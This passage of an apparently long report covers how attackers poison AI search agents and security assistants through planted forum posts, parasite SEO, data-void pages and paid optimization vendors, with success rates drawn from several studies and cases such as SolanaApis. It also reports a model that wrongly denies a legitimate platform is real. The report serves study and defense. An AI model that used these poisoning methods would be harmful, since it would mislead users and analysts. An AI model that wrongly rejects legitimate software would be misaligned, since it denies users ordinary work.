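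The main reason to expect security assistants to be misled less often than these agents is that they can check web pages against their organization's logs. None of these experiments gave the agent comparable evidence, such as records that could show a brand was fake or independent evidence of who bought which company. The results are therefore most relevant to alerts where the logs show little.

A security assistant checking a new domain may be easier to fool than the agents in these experiments, because there may be no honest coverage for it to find. According to *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), BrowseComp-Plus contains supporting documents that people have verified, so Salesforce's agents could find the correct answer. In Luo and Chen's test, models resisted best where they already knew the market. They recommended the fake brand in 23% of cases for phones and computers and in 82% for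 restaurants, and they were fooled more often in categories where models disagreed about which real brands to name. Models would know even less about a new domain than about restaurants. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini was among the most resistant models and searched only 1.4 times per question. They suspect that it relied on what it already knew, which wouldn't help with a new domain.

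A false page may also have less influence on an agent that reads many other pages. Luo and colleagues added to their survey an experiment of 3,520 simulated runs, in which ordinary promotional pages and injected commands had almost no effect. Pages that introduced an invented criterion for comparing products made the attacker's product the top choice in 16% to 28% of the reports. Reading more doesn't help in a data void, though, because there are no other pages on the subject.

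Of these tests, the consumer IT part of the study by Chen and colleagues is the closest in subject to security work. Its questions covered antivirus programs, VPN services, password managers and encrypted storage. The chain of citations worked best there, succeeding 65.7% of the time across the 13 models, compared with 18.2% for finance. This is some evidence about false claims that a tool is legitimate, but the user in the test wanted to know what to buy. An analyst wants to know whether a program already on a computer belongs there, and can often examine the program itself.

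It is hard to tell from attack tests alone how often a security assistant should answer "unknown". In a small additional test, Chen and colleagues asked two models about add-ons for OpenClaw, a genuine AI agent platform. Without any false pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 denied in eight of ten cases that the platform or a way to install add-ons for it was legitimate. When three false sources recommended an invented add-on, it refused in all ten cases, whereas GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install the add-on in all ten. A triage assistant that behaved like Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be hard to fool with a planted page, but it might send analysts many alerts about ordinary software it didn't recognize.

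## Fake posts on forums, question sites and code hosts

An attacker can put a false claim in front of a search agent without owning a website, because almost anyone can reply on a forum, answer a question on a help site or upload a project to GitHub, where programmers share code. AI search services draw heavily on this user-generated content. Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, appears in 11.3% of responses from ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Google AI Mode, according to Semrush figures in EMARKETER's *Reddit’s GEO crackdown could raise the stakes for AI visibility strategies*. The most detailed experiment on planted posts tested general research agents on consumer questions, and the clearest criminal case involved a cryptocurrency trader, so neither directly shows how a security assistant would behave.

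### How a few accounts can look like a crowd

For example, one forum account might ask whether a remote-support program is safe. A second replies that the user's company has used it for years, and a third adds that antivirus products flag it by mistake. One attacker may have written all three posts, in which case the thread deserves no more weight than a single anonymous post. The attacker can also upvote the replies to make it look as if other readers agree.

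The false accounts don't have to outnumber the genuine ones. Moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, described how marketing agencies start a thread with a vague question that many members have an opinion on. Genuine members fill the thread, and the agency's accounts then slip in mentions of a brand. Some of these accounts first build a history of unrelated posts, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026).

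A moderator gave another example in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone asked for advice about cholesterol, posted screenshots from an app, waited for comments, and then added a link to the app, claiming people kept asking for it. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

Some groups coordinate openly. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a subreddit about feeding misinformation to AI systems that gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. According to AdNews, such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Trump is widely covered, but few reliable pages discuss whether he had rabies. Evidently, a well-covered subject can contain small data voids. A well-known program may also have one around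 an unusual claim about it.

### Adding to a page that agents already read

A new website has to get into the search index and then rank above other pages. An attacker can avoid most of that work by replying in a thread that already ranks well, a practice search marketers call "parasite SEO". Reddit users had noticed by 2024 that posts there could rank highly on Google within minutes, according to 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google*. The attacker's claim also appears under a familiar site's name, among genuine posts. But the attacker doesn't control the rest of the page, so another user can contradict the claim and a moderator can delete it.

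In a study first posted in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech measured how predictably agents return to the same pages. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which all used Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from eight user-generated platforms, and Reddit supplied more than half of those pages.

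The researchers counted a user-written page as recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions on the same topic. STORM had 163 such pages, Co-STORM had 54 and OmniThink had 40, and each agent had at least one recurring page in at least 10 of the 11 topics. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. On antivirus software, six pages recurred for STORM, four for OmniThink and one for Co-STORM. About two-thirds of Co-STORM's recurring pages also recurred for STORM, so an attacker who studied one agent would learn a good deal about another that used the same search engine.

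Several of the antivirus questions led to the same page partly because they were so similar. All 11 were versions of "best antivirus software 2026", most of them rephrased by a language model. Alerts from the same detection rule can also lead to similar searches, but the domain or file hash in the query will often differ.

### The simulated attack

To test an attack without misleading real users, Zhang and colleagues placed software between each agent and the search service. When a search returned a page they had chosen, the software added about 13 words promoting an invented product to the end of the page's snippet, which typically had about 25 words. The false text therefore reached an agent only when a real search returned the chosen page, and it never appeared on the live web.

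For each agent and topic, they altered the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often in earlier, unaltered runs. The results were:

| Result (%) | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, all runs | 60.6 | 76.2 | 57.4 |
| Altered page cited, all runs | 60.6 | 55.2 | 34.4 |
| Invented product mentioned, all runs | 30.7 | 37.1 | 21.7 |
| Altered page cited, given exposure | 100.0 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
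| Invented product mentioned, given exposure | 50.6 | 48.6 | 37.8 |

The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of generated reports that mention the invented product, but in the results this is the mention rate given exposure. Across all runs, the product appeared in 22% to 37% of reports. For Co-STORM, multiplying the exposure rate (0.606) by the mention rate given exposure (0.506) gives an overall rate of 30.7%. In an interview with Indicator, Triedman used a lower range of 20% to 40% and put the cost of a run at about two cents.

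An agent can cite a thread without adopting its false claim, for example by drawing on a genuine post and leaving out the invented product. Mentioning the product is closer to adoption, but a mention is still easier to achieve than a changed verdict. An agent that has found four real restaurants can add a fake fifth without dropping any of them, whereas a triage assistant must choose between malicious and benign.

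With three altered pages per topic instead of one, exposure rose to 66–88% and the overall mention rate to 33–46%. Altering every page the agent found in one subreddit raised STORM's mention rate further, to 51%, but OmniThink's was 20%, slightly lower than with a single altered page.

The researchers also tested full Reddit threads instead of snippets. They added about 130 words to the end of each of three threads per topic, and the false text made up at most 4% of what the agent retrieved. The mention rates given exposure were 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink. These rates were 9 to 12 points lower than in the three-page test. The paper compares them with the one-page snippet test instead, which makes the effect of the longer text look small. Reading whole threads evidently helps somewhat, but far too little to rely on.

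In the antivirus topic, the agents mentioned the invented product in 50% (Co-STORM), 60% (STORM) and 20% (OmniThink) of the runs with exposure. There were only 11 questions, so a single run changes these rates by at least nine points. Zhang and colleagues don't give the exposure rate for this topic, so readers can't calculate the overall rate. Mention rates ranged from 45% to 100% for an invented roadside assistance service and from 0% to 30% for an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect the model was more skeptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. It might also be more skeptical of a stranger's assurance that a program is safe, but they did not test that.

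Two features of the study favored the attacker. The researchers chose the pages from each agent's own searches, which an attacker could imitate with an open-source agent but could only estimate for a commercial one. They also had most of the test questions when they wrote the false text. Placing the text at the end of the page worked against the attacker, because some agents cut long pages short. The use of an old, small model probably makes less difference than one might expect, because the mention rates given exposure are not far from the fooled rates that Bi and colleagues found with much newer models, though the tasks differ.

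### Why obscure subjects had low exposure

The method hardly worked for supplements. In the weight-loss topic, none of the three agents encountered the altered page. In the muscle-building topic, only OmniThink did, and it never mentioned the invented product. Few user-written pages kept appearing in the results for these questions, and Zhang and colleagues think health authorities and similar sources dominated the results for weight loss.

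A later test on Co-STORM used 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about peptides and other substances with little medical evidence. Exposure was 21.5%, about a third of the rate in the main experiment, because the questions covered many different substances instead of rephrasing a few questions, so one page could reach fewer of them. The invented compound appeared in 10% of all reports. When Co-STORM was exposed to the page, it mentioned the compound 46.5% of the time, almost the same rate as before.

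A newly registered domain or newly made file also has no recurring page, but for a different reason. A forum thread about supplements competes with many other web pages, whereas almost no pages mention a new domain. An attacker can't hijack an existing discussion of the domain, but a new post that contains its name may be the only search result. Low exposure for supplements therefore doesn't imply low exposure for an obscure indicator, but it does suggest that a comment in a popular thread on general malware questions would be a poor way to reach an assistant searching for one domain.

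The method suits names that appear in many alerts, such as the name of a common administration tool or a detection rule. Assistants at different organizations might well find the same old forum thread about one of these names. A false reply there would compete with honest ones, but it could affect many investigations without the attacker knowing the details of any of them.

### Gemini and OpenAI

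Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research the same 176 questions and examined the sources their reports cited. Of Gemini's 5,157 citations, 623 (12.1%) were to the eight user-generated platforms, compared with three of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). Across all 11 topics, Gemini cited 102 pages repeatedly. It cited one YouTube video about canceling Xfinity, an internet service, for 19 questions.

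Zhang and colleagues didn't attack either system. Both run their searches on the companies' own servers, where outsiders can't alter the results, so a test would have required putting false posts on the live web. The researchers considered this unethical because the posts could mislead other people and pollute search indexes.

The gap between 12.1% and 0.4% reflects only what the systems cited. OpenAI's system might rarely retrieve forum pages, or it might read them but cite other sources, in which case a false post could still influence the report. Its low figure may also be specific to this product or these questions. Zhang and colleagues refer to an earlier study by Mochizuki and colleagues, in which 7% to 30% of the sources cited by three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, were easy for outsiders to modify.

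A more important limitation for security work is that the count covers only Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. It leaves out GitHub, Stack Overflow and the support forums of software companies, which a security assistant would probably consult much more often than Instagram. In some of the printed examples, the agents cited a similar forum run by Xfinity. The share of pages that outsiders could write on was therefore higher than reported, and the study doesn't show how much higher it would be for questions about malware.

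### The fake Solana interface

Criminals have already used code hosts and forums to make a malicious service look established. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes SolanaApis, a fake programming interface that other programs could call, supposedly to trade cryptocurrency on the Solana blockchain. Developers who built it into their programs sent their transactions to the attacker's wallet.

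The attacker promoted the malicious interface with blog tutorials, questions and answers on forums, and dozens of GitHub projects. Several GitHub accounts shared one of these projects, a trading bot with the interface hidden inside. The accounts had detailed biographies, profile pictures, linked social media and a believable coding history. Netcraft notes that most AI coding assistants already weigh the credibility of the account behind a piece of code. The fake accounts had many of the features such a check would look for.

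Netcraft found at least five victims who had copied the code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tools. Those signs don't prove that an AI tool suggested the code, since a developer could have found a tutorial or a GitHub project directly. Netcraft's view that the attacker designed the accounts to get into AI training data is also an inference.

Better evidence links an AI system to an earlier loss. In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT for help with a trading bot and received code that sent the trader's private key, the secret that controls a wallet, to SolanaApis. According to CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, someone emptied the wallet within 30 minutes, taking $2,500. The trader followed the money to a wallet that had received over $100,000. ChainCatcher reports this as a sign that there may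 have been other victims.

Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, called the incident an "AI poisoning" attack. CryptoSlate's editors disagreed because a screenshot of the answer included a list of sources, which makes it more likely that ChatGPT found the interface through a live web search. If they are right, the incident involved both exposure and adoption on a commercial service, with real money lost, and removing the pages could have prevented later cases.

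If a security assistant had investigated a company computer that had contacted SolanaApis, its search could have returned the same pages, with tutorials and code that made the service look ordinary. The code itself was much better evidence. As heise online's *ChatGPT* points out, people shouldn't give out private keys, so a program that sends one to a website is suspicious however many developers seem to use it. An assistant with access to the program could have rejected the claim that the service was ordinary for that reason, but not one that saw only an encrypted connection in the network logs.

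The GitHub accounts vouched for harmful code, but Netcraft doesn't describe them dismissing an antivirus warning as a false positive. Replies that do this are harder to judge because they are often honest and correct. For example, the harmless image request that the SOC AI Companion first declared malicious was a real false positive. A reply is relevant only if it concerns the same file as the alert. Malware can have the same name and icon as a legitimate program, so a reply that gives only the name can't clear the file. If the reply gives a hash, the assistant can compare it with the file's hash, but a match proves only that the reply concerns the same file, not that its author is telling the truth.

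### Moderation after the study

Zhang and colleagues write that several online communities reported manipulation and changed their moderation after a draft of the paper came out. The best-documented change is on r/biohackers, where moderators stopped new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy in late May 2026 and moved the subject to weekly threads. The draft had appeared before that, on May 22, according to Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend*, but the timing alone doesn't show that the study caused the change. In their announcement, quoted in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators blamed companies that used the forum to influence AI search, along with a flood of posts about peptides. 404 Media didn't cover the study until the following week, and the moderators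 probably would have acted without it.

Reddit has since stepped up its own enforcement. It announced in July that its automated systems had caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Volunteer moderators made more than 52% of removals in the second half of 2025. Without an estimate of how much spam the systems missed, these figures don't show how likely a false post is to survive.

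*Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) describes a 60-day test by OtterlyAI, which sells a tool for tracking brands in AI search. The company created four subreddits and artificially increased the activity in them. They reached 1,485 subscribers and 474 citations by AI systems before Reddit removed all four, along with their 240 posts, for content manipulation. Because the company had created the communities itself, their size and activity were not evidence of independent interest.

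Removal hurts a brand that needs to stay visible for months, but an attacker may need a false post only until an assistant closes the first alerts. The founder of one marketing agency said in the Bloomberg report carried by The Star that ChatGPT had cited some of the agency's posts within a day, and that the agency keeps publishing new posts to replace deleted ones. Deleted text can also stay in search results for a while. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long planted posts survive, so it is unknown how well moderation protects a security assistant.

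### Signs of coordination

New accounts that agree with each other are a warning sign, but someone with an infected computer may also join a forum just to ask for help. An old account isn't proof of honesty, because marketers build up account histories or buy existing accounts. Reddit users can now hide their posting history, and moderators have noticed bot farms doing this, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21 Huffman reveals 23 million spam views blocked daily*. A hidden history is still weak evidence of a fake account, because people also hide theirs for privacy.

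Posts that appear around the same time can come from a campaign or from thousands of people affected by a faulty antivirus update that morning. Wording is also an unreliable sign, because honest users paste the same vendor statement and an attacker can have a language model write every reply differently. An account that discusses only one program may belong to a paid promoter or to the program's developer, who has a good reason to answer questions about it.

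Votes are weak evidence too. Reddit revokes about 2 million inauthentic votes a day, and an outsider can't tell how many remain. A lack of objections to a post doesn't mean much either, because a forum's moderators can delete any reply that contradicts them, and some of the agency's customers have become moderators by creating their own subreddits.

If coordinated threads are rare, even a fairly good sign of coordination would mostly flag honest ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 threads about antivirus detections are coordinated, and that several new accounts agree within an hour in 60% of the coordinated threads and 5% of the honest ones. Flagging every thread with that pattern would catch 60 coordinated threads and 495 honest ones, so only about 11% of the flagged threads would be coordinated. The r/biohackers moderators similarly worry that stricter rules would also punish members who had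 done nothing wrong.

Platforms can detect fake accounts better than outsiders can because they see information that outsiders don't. Reddit, for example, checks for suspicious signals when someone creates an account. A search agent usually gets the text and perhaps the usernames, dates and votes, but a 25-word snippet may leave those out. A security assistant therefore can't easily prove that several accounts belong to one person.

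A moderator needs a reason to delete a post, but an assistant can avoid the main error, counting each reply as a separate source, without proving that any account is fake. It could treat a thread as one source of unknown reliability unless a reply contains something it can check, such as a matching hash or a link to a vendor's analysis of the same file. A dozen accounts that merely agreed with each other would then add nothing. An honest user who examined the file would lose little, because the assistant could still check the details they posted.

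## Tests and measurements of live AI search services

Zhang and colleagues kept their false posts off the live web because real people might have believed them. Other researchers have reduced that risk by inventing a harmless subject, such as a product or a technical term, publishing false pages about it and asking commercial assistants to explain it. If an answer includes a distinctive detail from those pages, the detail almost certainly came from them. Researchers can also collect the pages that assistants already cite, without planting any, and try to work out who published them. These measurements can capture real manipulation, but they seldom show what the publisher intended.

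Most of this work concerns consumer products and made-up concepts. None of the tests described here asked a security assistant about an indicator.

### The Apollo-9 fitness tracker

On March 15, 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) showed on its annual consumer rights program how the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that doesn't exist, had been marketed. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), an industry insider working at CCTV's request used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program sold openly on a Chinese shopping site, to produce reviews by fictional customers and endorsements by fictional experts. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that there were more than ten fake articles. They credited the tracker with "quantum-entanglement sensors", among other nonsensical claims.

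China Media Project reports that a popular chatbot was recommending the fake Apollo-9 tracker within hours, and that several were three days later. TechRepublic's *China Probe*, which relays the South China Morning Post's report, mentions two chatbots. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) says that an unnamed chatbot offered the tracker to users who asked for smart wristbands. The fake therefore appeared in answers to a general request, where it competed with real products, which is harder than filling a data void. These accounts don't give the number of questions asked or of chatbots that didn't recommend the tracker, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

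A day after the broadcast, some users were still getting the recommendation, though most chatbots soon stated that the product wasn't real. By then, the show and news reports about it had provided the accurate coverage that had been missing. A false page about an obscure domain would rarely get such a public correction and might last much longer.

Vendors also kept selling the service after the broadcast. In June, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that they had mostly changed their wording, offering "source management" instead of promising to influence a model's answers.

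### One planted page for each subject

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, New York University Abu Dhabi, 2026) reports a live test large enough to estimate a success rate. The researchers devised 56 subjects with little or no coverage and published one page of 700 to 1,000 words about each. One page claimed that small aircraft are always red because the color shows up well in haze. Another defined "algorithmic sanctuary zones" as places without sensors or tracking. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every subject in neutral, excited and skeptical tones, producing 504 answers.

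The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source for something the answer said. The result depended heavily on the website that hosted it:

| Website hosting the planted page | Gemini (%) | ChatGPT (%) | Sonar Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, over six years old | 78.3 | 38.4 | 51.7 |
| New site, submitted to Google | 14.3 | 42.9 | 30.2 |
| New site, not submitted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

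The zeros are only somewhat reassuring, because an attacker can easily submit a page to Google. Google indexed the submitted pages and those on the established site within two days. AI companies' crawlers took ten days to reach the established site, the only one where Guerra and colleagues could observe them. An attacker front-running with a new domain would therefore want some lead time.

Optimizing the text made no large difference. Most of the pages had features that earlier research associates with being cited, such as statistics, a summary near the top and references to other sites. The ten pages without these features did about as well, though ten pages are too few to rule out a modest effect.

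Skeptical wording didn't do much to keep the planted page out of answers either. The page appeared in 28% of the answers to skeptical questions and 34% of the answers to excited ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Skeptical questions did produce more warnings. Of the answers that used or cited the planted content, 18 of 44 expressed some doubt after a skeptical question, compared with eight of 50 after a neutral one. This matters for triage because an automated assistant probably phrases most of its questions neutrally, and so would get fewer warnings.

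When the researchers also added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the success rate rose from 29% to 39% for ChatGPT and by 5 to 7 percentage points for the other two services. In their scenario, a manipulator teaches people which words to search for. An attacker could supply those words through the attack itself, because an assistant may include a program's name or description in its query along with the domain, and the attacker may have chosen all three.

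One invented subject, "dual-proof login", comes close to security because it is a made-up name for two-factor authentication. But a question about what a term means is easier to answer harmlessly than a question about whether to close an alert. In a closer test, researchers would register a domain, plant a page about it and ask commercial assistants for a verdict. A domain registered for research is benign, so a page that says so would be true, and the researchers would have to plant something else, such as a false owner or a false accusation.

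### How quickly the claims spread and how long they last

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and the main Chinese assistants. The Fudan University team used ordinary accounts to publish articles on sites that the services already cited often, and included distinctive phrases and figures as markers. A marker in an answer is better evidence than a link that the service adopted the article's claims, although an answer can also repeat a claim in order to question it.

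For an invented concept, eight of the ten services cited the planted articles within a week. Of the answers each service gave on the day it first cited the articles, 63% linked to a planted article and 32% contained a marker. Doubao, a ByteDance chatbot, repeated a marker in 66% of these answers, Grok in 53% and ChatGPT in 10%. Perplexity linked to the articles in 37% of its answers but never repeated a marker.

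Citations were rarer for an opinion on a subject that people had already discussed at length (19% of answers had a link, 4% a marker). This fits the theory that honest coverage dilutes false coverage. But an invented product, as new to the web as the invented concept, got links in only 36% of answers and markers in 5%, and only three services cited it. The questions were about what to buy, so real products could compete with it. A data void therefore seems to depend on the question as well as the name. For example, a planted page has less competition when the question is "What is this domain?" than when it is "Which of these connections looks suspicious?"

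To check that the result didn't depend on one concept, Liu and colleagues invented ten more subjects, mostly everyday ones such as foods and places, and published three posts about each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one service's answers. Of the 2,100 answers, 32% included a link and 29% included a marker.

The choice of website mattered in this experiment too. Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of matching articles about obscure places and published one of each pair on a site that the services often cited and the other on a site they seldom or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared first every time. The other sites needed at least 20 posts to get a first citation or marker, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citation within a week. Together with the zeros for unsubmitted pages in Abu Dhabi, this suggests that an attacker would often do better on somebody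 else's website than on a new one. Many such sites were open to newcomers. GitHub required only an email address for an account, and the researchers met no limit within 20 posts. Reddit was much harder to use because it had requirements for new accounts and strict deletion.

The first citations took from one day to more than five days to appear. After 11 days, the team deleted all the articles from the main experiment and kept asking its questions. Citations declined but didn't stop, and Doubao was still citing the deleted pages about the invented concept when the test ended four days later. A security team's assistant may therefore go on citing a planted page for days after it is taken down, and an analyst who clicks on the link to check the evidence will find nothing there.

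Attackers can also pay others to plant false content. For $14, Liu and colleagues had a GEO vendor promote an invented imaging method called PedoSAT. The vendor delivered 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes of payment, and an hour later Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. One purchase with one confirmed success is too little to judge how reliable such vendors are, but it does show that an attacker may not always need to publish in advance. If a service cites new posts as quickly as Doubao did, a false account published after the first alert could still reach investigators the same day.

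Outsiders can't tell from a finished answer whether the service never retrieved a planted page or read it and rejected it. Zhang and colleagues could separate the two because they controlled what the agents received. A live test measures the combined result of exposure and adoption under real conditions, but a security team would want to know at which step the attack failed, because a service that missed a page today may find it tomorrow.

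### False claims with something to contradict them

Tests with invented subjects model a new domain well, but they leave the assistant no true information to find. In June 2026, the AI security company Lasso Security reported a test of a false claim about a real disease. It built an ordinary-looking site with gluten-free recipes and one dangerous falsehood, that colloidal silver can heal celiac disease. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) summarizes the results of 5,525 runs across five models and 24 techniques.

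The most effective technique was surrounding the page with fake editorial articles that repeated its claim. Llama-4-Maverick then promoted the claim in 92% of runs, and in 98% when the material also took the form of a ranked list. With that combination, GPT-4o-mini promoted the claim in 84% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 partly resisted, while Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted consistently. As in the experiments with fabricated product pages, the models often treated repetition across the attacker's own sites as independent support.

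These figures are hard to compare with those from the other live tests because Underhill doesn't say whether the models found the pages by searching or received them from Lasso. If Lasso supplied the pages, the test covered only adoption. The introduction to CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026), an interview with Lasso's researcher Eliya Saban, describes the model as persuaded by information it "retrieved and trusted", which doesn't settle the question. Grok and Claude may also have resisted partly because of medical knowledge from training.

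The marketing software company Ahrefs created a website for a fictional company, including an official FAQ, and then spread conflicting stories about the company elsewhere, including a fake investigation on the blogging site Medium. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* reports that five assistants (Gemini, Grok, Google's AI Mode, Perplexity and Copilot) relied on the Medium article over the official answers and repeated its invented founder and location. Another assistant never gave a false answer, but it never used the official website.

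Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* objects that the test was less about AI being fooled than about which kind of content ranks best. The objection has some merit, because the official version was fiction too and an assistant had no outside facts to help it choose between versions. But investigators of a new domain are in a similar position, and the result suggests that assistants can favor a detailed story over a short denial. Telling assistants to prefer the official website wouldn't solve the problem in security, because the attacker controls the official website of a malicious domain.

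### Tracing a publishing network into AI answers

To find out how much planted content assistants cite in ordinary use, researchers have to identify the planted pages without having written them. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, started with the only paid articles they could be sure of, two that they had bought from a Chinese GEO vendor to promote a fictitious company. They looked at what else the publishing accounts had posted, extracted the names of the vendor's other clients, and searched for those names to find more accounts. An account counted as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and did at least one of the following:

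- promoted several clients;
- shared copied titles with another account for the same client;
- posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

Tang and colleagues repeated these steps and identified 3,755 accounts on the video site Bilibili and two other Chinese platforms. They analyzed 1,985 of these accounts, which had posted 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. The Bilibili accounts had a median of nine followers, so hardly anyone was reading them, and the network evidently relied on search engines and assistants to find its articles.

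The method is good at finding members of the network but may be poor at excluding ordinary accounts. A human annotator checked 72 accounts and found that 60 of the 65 the method had accepted did belong to the network. But the sample included only seven ordinary accounts, and the method had wrongly accepted five of them. The count of articles also relies on inference, because only 11% had an identified client's name in the title. The rest were labeled based on format, wording or the account's history. An annotator agreed with the labels for 89% of a sample of 153 articles.

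In October 2026, the team put ten questions of the kind the network targets to nine assistants. Excluding answers to a question about GEO vendors, the assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the team could retrieve. Network accounts had written 4.5% of these pages. The share rose to 7.2% when the team included copies on other sites, and to 20% when it counted every page that named the client, including honest coverage. Wenxin, the assistant of the search company Baidu, was the most exposed, with 18% on the strictest count. It draws many of its sources from Baidu's own publishing platform, where the network was active. ChatGPT and DeepSeek cited no pages that the team could trace directly to a network account.

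The team chose the questions because the network targets them, so these figures are not shares of all AI citations. They also don't show that the network changed any answers. In another 334 answers, assistants named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68% of the time. Clients with more articles were no more likely to be named, and genuine coverage could explain why some were named. Answers that cited a page naming the client also named the client 59% of the time, compared with 15% for other answers, but this association doesn't show that the pages caused the mentions.

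The network's clearest trace in AI answers involved a bicycle brand that it promoted as the "king" in a supposed hierarchy of one king and four queens. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles naming the brand. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs. Google's AI Overviews named a rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion. Assistants also did fairly well when an official record existed. They mentioned a regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers about a stock-advice company that the network defended. Assistants might similarly mention that a domain is on a public blocklist.

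After the CCTV broadcast, which had displayed ranked lists, the share of ranking titles in the network's Bilibili articles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Titles that posed a buyer's question became more common. The timing doesn't prove that the vendor changed the titles to avoid detection, but a filter trained on the old ones would have become much less useful. The coordination between accounts changed less. Accounts posted about the same client in the same weeks, and pairs of accounts copied titles between platforms, typically about half an hour apart. A search company that holds the posting histories could detect these patterns, but a security assistant that reads one page at a time can't. Tang and colleagues recommend that assistant providers count pages from one coordinated group as dependent evidence.

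### Estimating how many pages are optimized

In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) used only a page's text to detect whether someone had optimized it for AI search. They assembled 3,200 texts, rewriting some with known generative engine optimization (GEO) methods. They trained a detector on pairs of texts so that its score would rise when someone had optimized a page for AI search and stay the same when a language model had merely polished the writing. On held-out texts, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.944, compared with 0.862 for the same model with ordinary training.

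The researchers then ran it on 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini's search had returned for 1,000 real users' queries. It flagged 898 of them, or 8.9%. The share was 7.0% for pages last modified in 2024 and 16.4% for those modified in 2026.

The 8.9% figure may be unreliable despite the detector's high score in the laboratory, because most pages in real search results are probably not optimized. Suppose a detector catches 95% of optimized pages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If only 4.3% of pages were optimized, it would still flag about 8.9%, and more than half of the flagged pages would be false alarms. The rise over time is also uncertain, because the detector's false-positive rate differed by about 11 percentage points between texts written by AI and by people. If the rate was higher for AI texts, some of the increase may only reflect the growing share of the web written by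 AI. Chu and colleagues call the results estimates, since nobody can be certain whether the author of a live page optimized it.

They also checked the sources that the flagged pages cited and rated 69% of 6,663 citations as hard to verify or lacking editorial accountability. The system audits only flagged pages, so we don't know whether ordinary pages cite better sources.

The larger problem for security is that signs of optimization don't show whether a page is deceptive, since a vendor may optimize an accurate report so that assistants find it, and an attacker may post false claims without optimizing them. In the Abu Dhabi experiment, pages without the usual GEO features did about as well as the rest, so an attacker could leave those features out with little loss and give a detector that looks for them less to find.

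### The dispute over the Pravda network

The experiments also bear on a political dispute about why AI answers link to the Pravda network. One explanation is that the network floods the web with its articles. The other, which Alyukov and colleagues drew from their audit of four chatbots, is that its pages fill data voids.

There is some evidence that publishing more articles about a subject gets it cited more often. Liu and colleagues published between one and 20 articles about different invented subjects on the Chinese portal Sohu. The ten services produced 24 citations for the subject with one article and 128 for the subject with 20. Citations therefore rose only about fivefold for 20 times as many articles, and some of the difference may come from the subjects themselves. Guerra and colleagues got their content into 31% of answers with one page per subject. In the Chinese publishing network,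 the number of articles about a client had no visible relation to how often assistants named it.

On balance, the lack of competing pages seems to matter more than the number of planted ones, which supports Alyukov and colleagues' explanation. Neither their audit nor these experiments can show what Pravda's operators intend, because articles written to influence human readers would leave the same links in AI answers as articles written for chatbots. If data voids are the main cause, fact-checkers could reduce the problem by publishing on narrow claims before people ask assistants about them, but security researchers can't do the same for a domain they haven't heard of yet.

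## Web pages that say whether a file or website is safe

A search for a file name, hash or domain often leads to types of pages that existed before anyone wrote for AI search. These include automatically generated pages about files, website checkers with trust scores, articles about whether a site is a scam, and malware removal guides. Most of their publishers write for worried computer users. An attacker can sometimes get a reassuring result from such a page without writing anything, by using a file or domain that is too new for anyone to have examined.

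### Four results that are easy to confuse

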